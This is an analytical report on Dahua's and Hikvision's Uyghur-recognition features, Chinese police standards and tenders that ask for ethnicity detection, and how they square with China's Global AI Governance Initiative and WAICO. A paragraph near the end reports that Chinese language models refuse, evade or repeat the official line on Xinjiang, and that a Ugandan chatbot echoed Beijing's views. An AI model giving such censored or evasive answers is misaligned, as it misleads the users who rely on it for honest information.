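The code was available both on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and on Dahua's own website. The Los Angeles Times wrote that Dahua had posted it on GitHub, while Borak and Healy both traced it to Dahua's website. The Daily Beast reported that Bazanski came across it on GitHub. Ciro Santilli, a programmer and fierce opponent of the Chinese Communist Party, downloaded the kit from Dahua's official site before the company removed it, and found the same label in it. He wrote in *EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR*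 that the GitHub copy was probably unofficial. He also published the file's name and digital fingerprint, so anyone else with a copy can check his claim without trusting his politics. The version number ends in 200407, apparently for 7 April 2020. If so, the Daily Beast's suggestion that an engineer had briefly posted the code by mistake is probably wrong, since Dahua had been distributing a finished release.

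Dahua told Borak that it "does not sell products that feature [an] ethnicity-focused recognition function". The kit was free, so the denial might be literally true of it. Dahua did not explain why its products would need a label for Uyghurs.

### "Real-time Uyghur warnings"

Three months later, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times found the function in documents for Heart of City, software that Dahua offers to police for combining camera feeds with other police data. Dahua documents of December 2019 and March 2020 listed "real-time Uyghur warnings" among its features. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), the warning worked only with equipment that could "support reporting Uighur attributes". The SDK had a label for this kind of result. Together, the two finds suggest that Dahua had written at least part of the function into code.

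Dahua also offered a warning for "non-local Uighurs", and a police guide had a category for "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations". A camera cannot show where a person is registered as living or what inclinations they hide, so these features would presumably also need face recognition to match a face to residence records or a police list. Healy did not know what criteria put a person in the terrorism category, but noted reports that a full beard or visits to a mosque could be enough.

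Dahua did not respond to the newspaper before publication. Afterwards it described the papers as historical internal design documents. In an open letter to Dahua's employees, IPVM summed up the company's excuse as a claim that it had repeatedly specified the function but not developed it.

In November 2020, Dahua had denied selling such a function. Now it conceded that it had designed one. The two statements are compatible, because companies do drop planned features. But Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reported that IPVM found the documents on Dahua's product support portal, so the word "internal" does not fit them. The "historical" papers were also less than a year old when Dahua issued its first denial. Dahua changed its explanation again in 2022, after IPVM found further ethnicity specifications in its camera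 documentation. According to Biometric Update, it said it was "deeply troubled and concerned" and thanked IPVM for pointing out an "error".

Dahua's documents do not establish that any police force received a Uyghur warning. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear whether anyone had put the features into use, and Biometric Update's headline that Dahua's systems "sent" warnings went too far. So did the Uyghur Human Rights Project's October 2023 briefing, *Dahua’s Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, which stated as fact that camera networks "are configured to send alerts to police" when they detect Uyghurs. The same month, Dahua joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business. UHRP's advocacy director, Louisa Greve, objected in Rollet (2023), *Dahua Joins UN Compact Prohibiting Human Rights Abuses, Despite Own Record*, that the company was "offering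 'Uyghur warnings' to Xinjiang police". "Offering" fairly describes the documents, but neither the Los Angeles Times nor Healy identified a police customer in Xinjiang or elsewhere.

The race categories did reach a customer abroad. Daniel Lewkovitz, who runs an Australian security company, found a race filter in Dahua's SmartPSS program while searching footage to help the police. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was "absolutely appalled" and would stop using Dahua.

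### The police standards

Chinese authorities publish technical standards for surveillance systems, which officials use to write tenders. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, asked for "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" in a 2017 draft of a face recognition standard, so the companies did not invent this category on their own. IPVM never found a final version, and Healy wrote that the ministry had not published the draft.

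The standards the authorities did adopt do not name Uyghurs. IPVM published its report on them in March 2021. The table combines that report's main findings with those of Healy's white paper and Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. The prefix GA/T marks a national police standard, and DB marks a local one.

| Standard | Where it applies | Relevant content | Companies among the co-authors |
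|---|---|---|---|
| GA/T 1400.3-2017 | Nationwide | Ethnicity and skin colour as attributes police can search | Hikvision, Dahua, Uniview |
| GA/T 1756-2020 | Nationwide, from May 2021 | Skin colour: white, black, yellow, brown, other | Yitu |
| DB41/T 1514-2017 | Henan province | Ethnicity and skin colour in systems for housing estates | Hikvision |
| DB4403/T 43-2020 | Shenzhen | Ethnicity and skin colour in systems for industrial parks | Hikvision |

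Healy's expert report of 2021 wrongly calls DB4403/T 43-2020 a Xinjiang standard. The digits after DB identify the place, and 4403 is the code for Shenzhen. Every entry in the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's list of repealed local standards, *2026 年第一批深圳市地方标准废止清单* (2026), has the prefix DB4403. Healy's later white paper correctly assigns the standard to Shenzhen. The error probably arose because IPVM had also examined a Xinjiang standard, which Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* lists separately from Shenzhen's. The correction makes the practice look more widespread, since Shenzhen is more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang's capital.

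The ethnicity fields are officially only recommended. A supplier of the standards told IPVM that builders should treat "recommended" as mandatory, and a buyer can make any standard binding by citing it. In November 2020, a small housing project in Beijing required camera suppliers to meet a standard that allows sorting people by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle.

IPVM argues that "ethnicity" in these texts means "Uyghur". Besides the 2017 draft, it cites Bresee, a face recognition company in the same group as Uniview. Bresee's website once said that the ethnicity code was meant for tracking Uyghurs. This is good evidence of how one supplier understood the code. But a database field for ethnicity can hold any group, and police can fill it from identity records, which state a person's ethnicity, without analysing a face. Greg Walton, an expert on Chinese surveillance, told Asher-Schapiro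 that many police databases already have such fields but that officers do not always fill them in. He thought the standards showed what the government wanted to collect. Other experts were also unsure how widely ethnicity recognition was used.

Dahua called reports that it had helped draft standards for detecting ethnic groups "false" and said it had not worked on "the database section of the document that mentions ethnic groups". This distinction is strange for GA/T 1400.3-2017, because the whole document concerns databases. The Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024) cites its title as "database technical requirements". Dahua may have meant one of the annexes. Co-authorship does not show which company wrote which line, so the denial could be true in that sense. Hikvision replied that it respects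 human rights and does not oversee the operation of its products, but did not address its part in writing the rules for them.

### The tenders outside Xinjiang

Tenders are more specific than the standards because they identify a public body that is seeking to buy Uyghur recognition. IPVM found 12 such projects from January 2018 to October 2019, all outside Xinjiang. They came from 11 provinces, regions and large cities, including Beijing and Chongqing. Most of the buyers were police forces, but one was a unit of the paramilitary People's Armed Police in Qingdao.

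Gansu's provincial police wanted software that would automatically label faces by age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)". In Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, the buyer was a court, which wanted a face recognition system that could distinguish the same two groups. The tender from Suqian, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, was for modernising old housing estates, with cameras that would analyse passers-by for age, ethnicity, gender, glasses "or Uyghurs". (IPVM's list gives the buyer in Suqian as the police of Jingbian County, which is in another province and has its own entry, so this is probably a copying error.)

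Gansu's largest minority is the Hui, and Guangxi is the official homeland of the Zhuang, China's largest minority. If officials there had wanted general demographic data, they would have asked for those groups first. The Suqian tender fits IPVM's reading of the standards less well because it lists ethnicity and Uyghurs as separate items, but it still singles out Uyghurs.

These documents weaken the companies' suggestions that ethnicity labels were just careless wording. State customers across China were asking for the function, so the companies had a commercial reason to build it. The tenders also make it harder to present Uyghur recognition as a response to security problems in Xinjiang, which is how Beijing usually defends surveillance there. Local officials often copy specifications from one another, so the 12 tenders may not reflect independent decisions. If the officials copied the ministry's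 2017 draft, however, that would support IPVM's view that the demand came from the central government.

IPVM could not tell from the tenders which companies supplied the software. It is therefore impossible to match the Hikvision camera or Dahua's police platform to any of the 12 projects, or to say how many buyers received a system that could do what they had asked for.

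## The record set against China's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 18 October 2023, ten months after the Chengmai contract, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals to all countries, introduced with the words "we would like to suggest the following". It is not a treaty and creates no body to hear complaints, but it matters politically because Beijing has presented it ever since as the basis of its AI diplomacy. One proposal addresses ethnic discrimination, and the documents IPVM found are hard to reconcile with it.

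### The wording

That proposal asks countries to "avoid biases and discrimination based on ethnicities, beliefs, nationalities, genders, etc." It covers data collection, algorithm design, technology development, and the development and use of products. These stages closely match the steps in making a Uyghur alarm, from labelling faces to selling the product, so a vendor couldn't argue that the proposal concerns only the police who use the alarm.

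The Initiative's best-known phrase comes earlier, where it states that countries should take a "people-centered approach" to AI, with human wellbeing as the goal and "on the premise of ensuring social security". "Social security" here means the safety of society, not pensions. The term in the Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is 社会安全. The same sentence adds a second premise, respect for "the rights and interests of humanity". These are rights of humanity as a whole, and the sentence does not mention what individuals may demand of their own government.

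Another proposal calls for joint action against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It covers these groups' use of AI and does not address how the police may use AI to find them. But Beijing describes its Xinjiang policy as a fight against terrorism and extremism, so how the proposal would apply depends heavily on whom Beijing puts in these categories. Dahua's police guide included a category for Uyghurs with "hidden terrorist inclinations".

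In the Initiative, Beijing also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". The US Entity List is an obvious example of such measures, and the sentence makes no exception for sanctions over human rights. This position conflicts directly with what Uyghur groups want, however one reads the rest of the Initiative.

### From the Initiative to WAICO

Later documents kept the general language but mostly dropped the reference to ethnicity. The 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls for eliminating "discrimination and bias" in connection with training data, as well as algorithmic bias, but it does not name ethnicity or religion as grounds of discrimination. It asks for special attention only to women and children. Its point on the public sector gives healthcare, education and transport as examples, but not policing.

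Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, given in Shanghai on 17 July, again asked all countries to take a people-centred approach. The speech has no passage on ethnic discrimination. Xi warned that AI should not undermine "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries", but this wording refers to the cultures of countries and does not obviously protect a minority culture within one. Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably referring to American export controls, though Uyghur groups could make the same complaint about the Chinese police.

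The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. A summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), states that the organisation "adheres to the people-centered principle" and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". It does not mention ethnic discrimination. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists a "human-centric approach" to developing and applying AI among the purposes in Article 2. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, traces the people-centred language to the Initiative. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

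No major Western economy joined WAICO, but several of China's Central Asian neighbours did, including Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Five more countries, Iran and Vietnam among them, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that a Council makes WAICO's decisions and that respect for national sovereignty is one of the organisation's principles. WAICO is therefore an unlikely place for anyone to challenge a member's treatment of a minority.

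Beijing has not withdrawn the clause on ethnicity. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), submitted to a UN panel on science and technology that November, reuses the text of the Initiative.

### Beijing's case

Beijing's argument for the Initiative is mostly about fairness between countries. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, presents "people-centered" AI as the answer to whether the technology should be a tool for monopoly or a public good. Xiao (2026), vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, makes the fuller case in *China's vision for global AI governance*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN. Xiao calls the Initiative the "normative foundation" of China's approach and warns against turning AI governance into a means of "technological containment".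 Xiao also argues that better healthcare, farming and disaster prevention are more immediate concerns for many poorer countries than debates about the most advanced models. In July 2026, Xi made offers that fit this argument, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

This is a serious case, and the governments that joined WAICO evidently see merit in it. But it uses "people-centred" to describe how countries share the benefits of AI, and a government could share them generously abroad while still running ethnic alarms at home. Xiao does not mention the Uyghurs. The Foreign Ministry claimed in December 2020 that police use of face recognition did not target any ethnic group. If that were true, Beijing would have no inconsistency to explain. The tenders for software to pick out Uyghurs are the main reason to doubt it.

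### What Uyghur organisations ask for

UHRP, which had applauded the 2019 sanctions, published briefings on Hikvision and Dahua on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative, so they cannot be a response to it. *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023) called for "comprehensive sanctions, including procurement bans, export bans, and investment bans". Of these measures, the Entity List imposes only export restrictions.

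Setiwaldi's briefing relies heavily on IPVM's work. It describes a tender from Moyu County, which Uyghurs call Qaraqash, for 4,835 cameras around all 967 of the county's mosques and for video equipment to broadcast official sermons. The Initiative lists "beliefs" alongside ethnicities, and a camera at every mosque door singles out believers even without software that recognises Uyghurs. The briefing wrongly names Hikvision as the company that signed the Chengmai contract.

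Some of the most useful material in the companion briefing on Dahua is the company's own statements. The Uyghur Human Rights Project recounted that Dahua had committed "to never develop solutions to identify a single ethnic, racial or national group". An earlier statement, from 2021, had said only that the company did not provide ethnicity detection "in such regional markets", which left room for sales elsewhere. In July 2023 IPVM reported that Dahua was defending software that sorts people by skin colour as "a basic feature of a smart security solution". This doesn't strictly break the commitment, since a skin-colour filter sorts everyone rather than identifying a single group. But it is hard to reconcile with the Initiative, whose list of forbidden grounds for discrimination ends in "etc." and could hardly leave out skin colour.

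UHRP's next demand concerned the UN Global Compact, which Dahua had joined in October 2023. Hikvision announced on 6 February 2024 that it had joined too, calling this a "giant leap" for "#TechForGood". The next day, in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Demands the UN Global Compact Expel Genocide-Enabling Chinese Tech Companies* (2024), its director, Omer Kanat, said that camp survivors' accounts were "completely at odds" with that slogan. One survivor, Ovalbek Turdakun, had told IPVM that the cameras in his cell carried Hikvision's logo and served as virtual guards, keeping detainees from talking or even standing up. Kanat was criticising the company, but his argument would easily carry over to the Initiative's own version of the slogan, "AI for good".

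*China's Technogenocide*, a 2026 report published by Campaign for Uyghurs, makes a different set of proposals. Cota, Elkins and colleagues wrote it as a student project with the group as their client, so its recommendations are advice to Campaign for Uyghurs, not the group's own demands. They want US export controls to cover surveillance software and cloud computing. They explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count renting out computing power as an export, and that Chinese firms have used foreign data centres to use chips they could not buy. They also want AI developers to detect and block requests for help surveilling Uyghurs.

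### Who compares the principles with the practice

Angela Daly, a legal scholar then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, compared China's record with its stated AI principles four years before the Initiative existed. In GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), Daly examined two Chinese statements on AI ethics from that year, an industry alliance's draft pledge and a national committee's governance principles. Both had an article on fairness and justice. Daly wrote that the use of face recognition against Uyghurs "would seem not to comply" with either, and raised the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid real constraints. Daly found the same gap between principles and practice in Western democracies. Daly's proposed remedies include legally enforceable standards and a worldwide ban on face recognition.

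The closest recent equivalent is Yaqiu Wang's (2026) essay for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, titled *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Wang treats the Initiative as an example of how Beijing puts the sovereignty of states before the rights of individuals. On minorities, however, Wang instead cites a July 2025 statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and a Chinese–French statement of May 2024. Both mention respect for cultural and linguistic diversity, and Wang writes that China's algorithmic policing of minorities "runs contrary to these stated principles". The Initiative's own clause on discrimination would have made the argument stronger, because it names ethnicity and applies to the design of products, and because Beijing did not have to negotiate the wording with anyone.

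Wang worries more about censorship in exported AI models. Researchers have found that leading Chinese models refuse questions about Xinjiang, answer them evasively or repeat the official line. A Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba also echoed Beijing's views. The Uyghur Transitional Justice Database's *China’s Growing Global Influence* (October 2026) raises the same concern and contrasts the ethnic equality that China's constitution guarantees with the treatment of Uyghurs. It would be difficult to establish that censored answers break another of the Initiative's proposals, the one against using AI to manipulate public opinion abroad. That proposal is about purpose, and a model that its developers censored to satisfy Chinese law may also give censored answers abroad without anyone intending it.

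### The security proviso

A Chinese official might defend ethnicity recognition by pointing to the premise of "ensuring social security". That defence would fit official thinking, since Chinese policy treats the safety of AI as part of national security and social stability, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. If the safety of society is a condition of people-centred AI, a system the police consider necessary against terrorism could pass as people-centred.

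The text gives little support for this reading. The proviso belongs to the people-centred proposal, while the separate proposal on discrimination has no exception for security. Even the sentence containing the proviso lists the safety of society alongside respect for rights, without letting safety override rights. The practice also fits the defence poorly. A Uyghur alarm alerts the police to a person's probable ethnicity, not to anything the person has done. It is also not obvious what terrorist threat a court in Guangxi had in mind when it asked for Uyghur recognition.

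A better defence would be that recording a person's ethnicity is not necessarily "discrimination", because software can do it without treating them worse, and Chinese identity records already state ethnicity. That could make the ethnicity fields in the police standards acceptable, but not an alarm for Uyghurs alone, such as the one Huawei tested or Dahua's.

Beijing can still disagree, because the Initiative calls for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" and nobody has the authority to rule on what its terms mean.

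### A record older than the promise

Nearly everything IPVM found dates from 2017 to 2022, before the Initiative, so those findings can't show that Beijing broke the promises it made there. Beijing might even present the Initiative as a correction of earlier practice. By October 2023, Hikvision had said it had removed its minority-recognition function, a Huawei executive had said the company had stopped such work, and Megvii had promised never to develop the technology.

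This defence is weak because the promise was not new. Article 4 of China's constitution guarantees the equality of the country's nationalities and forbids discrimination against them, although, as GISWatch explained, people cannot enforce a constitutional right in court unless an ordinary law also contains it. The national committee's principle of fairness and justice dates from June 2019, before both Dahua's documents on Uyghur warnings and the police standard on skin colour. A similar earlier commitment therefore did not stop a large company and the police from writing such specifications. The older record cannot prove a breach of the Initiative, but it is a good reason to expect little from another unenforceable statement.

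Beijing could have eased that doubt with little effort by removing the ethnicity fields from its police standards. Yet a provincial standard that Shaanxi issued in 2024 still cited GA/T 1400.3-2017, the national standard with such a field. The citation shows that the old standard remained in circulation after the Initiative, but not whether any system in Shaanxi fills in the ethnicity field.

### Evidence from after October 2023

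The evidence for these years is thinner than IPVM's. The most direct is a June 2024 report by the German outlet Table.Media, which found public tenders for software to identify Uyghurs. The tenders described real-time alerts and links to police databases. According to *China's AI Surveillance of Uyghurs Raises Human Rights Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the authorities were reportedly using cameras in cities such as Shanghai and Chengdu to compile profiles of Uyghurs' movements.

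If all of this is recent, it plainly contradicts the Initiative. But the summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, covers efforts over six years and doesn't date the individual tenders, so some or most of them may predate October 2023. It also describes the case as an "active deployment", which a tender alone can't show. Tenders from 2024 would at least show that demand continued after both the sanctions and the Initiative's promise.

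Ryan and colleagues have firmer evidence about a different technology, language models for minority languages. They describe a national laboratory that the Ministry of Education set up in 2023 at Minzu University of China in Beijing, where researchers develop models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The laboratory's stated aim is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect posts in these languages, including pictures and video, detect sensitive topics and sentiment, and issue early warnings. It intends the platform for countries along the Belt and Road as well as for China's minority regions. Commercial developers have little reason to build models for so few speakers, so the state pays for them.

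The software analyses the text and audio people post and does not classify faces. The laboratory could also answer that China censors Mandarin speakers too, and that it is only extending the same control to languages existing tools handle badly. That partly answers a charge of unequal treatment, but it is weakened by the laboratory's own justification for the research, the need to maintain "national stability and ethnic unity", which treats minorities' conversations as a particular danger. Ryan and colleagues admit that their evidence is "necessarily partial". They write that the government is developing such systems and "in some cases already testing" them, but do not show one in routine use against Uyghurs.

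Cota and colleagues add that entities linked to the Communist Party have tried to use ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, to help design surveillance tools for use on Uyghurs. These attempts are evidence of intent, but they do not establish that anyone built the tools.

The Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, may give the police new reasons to want such tools. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. They made this forecast four months after the law came into force. If they are right, the software will probably be the kind the Minzu laboratory is working on, since recognising a Uyghur face on camera does not reveal what a parent says at home.
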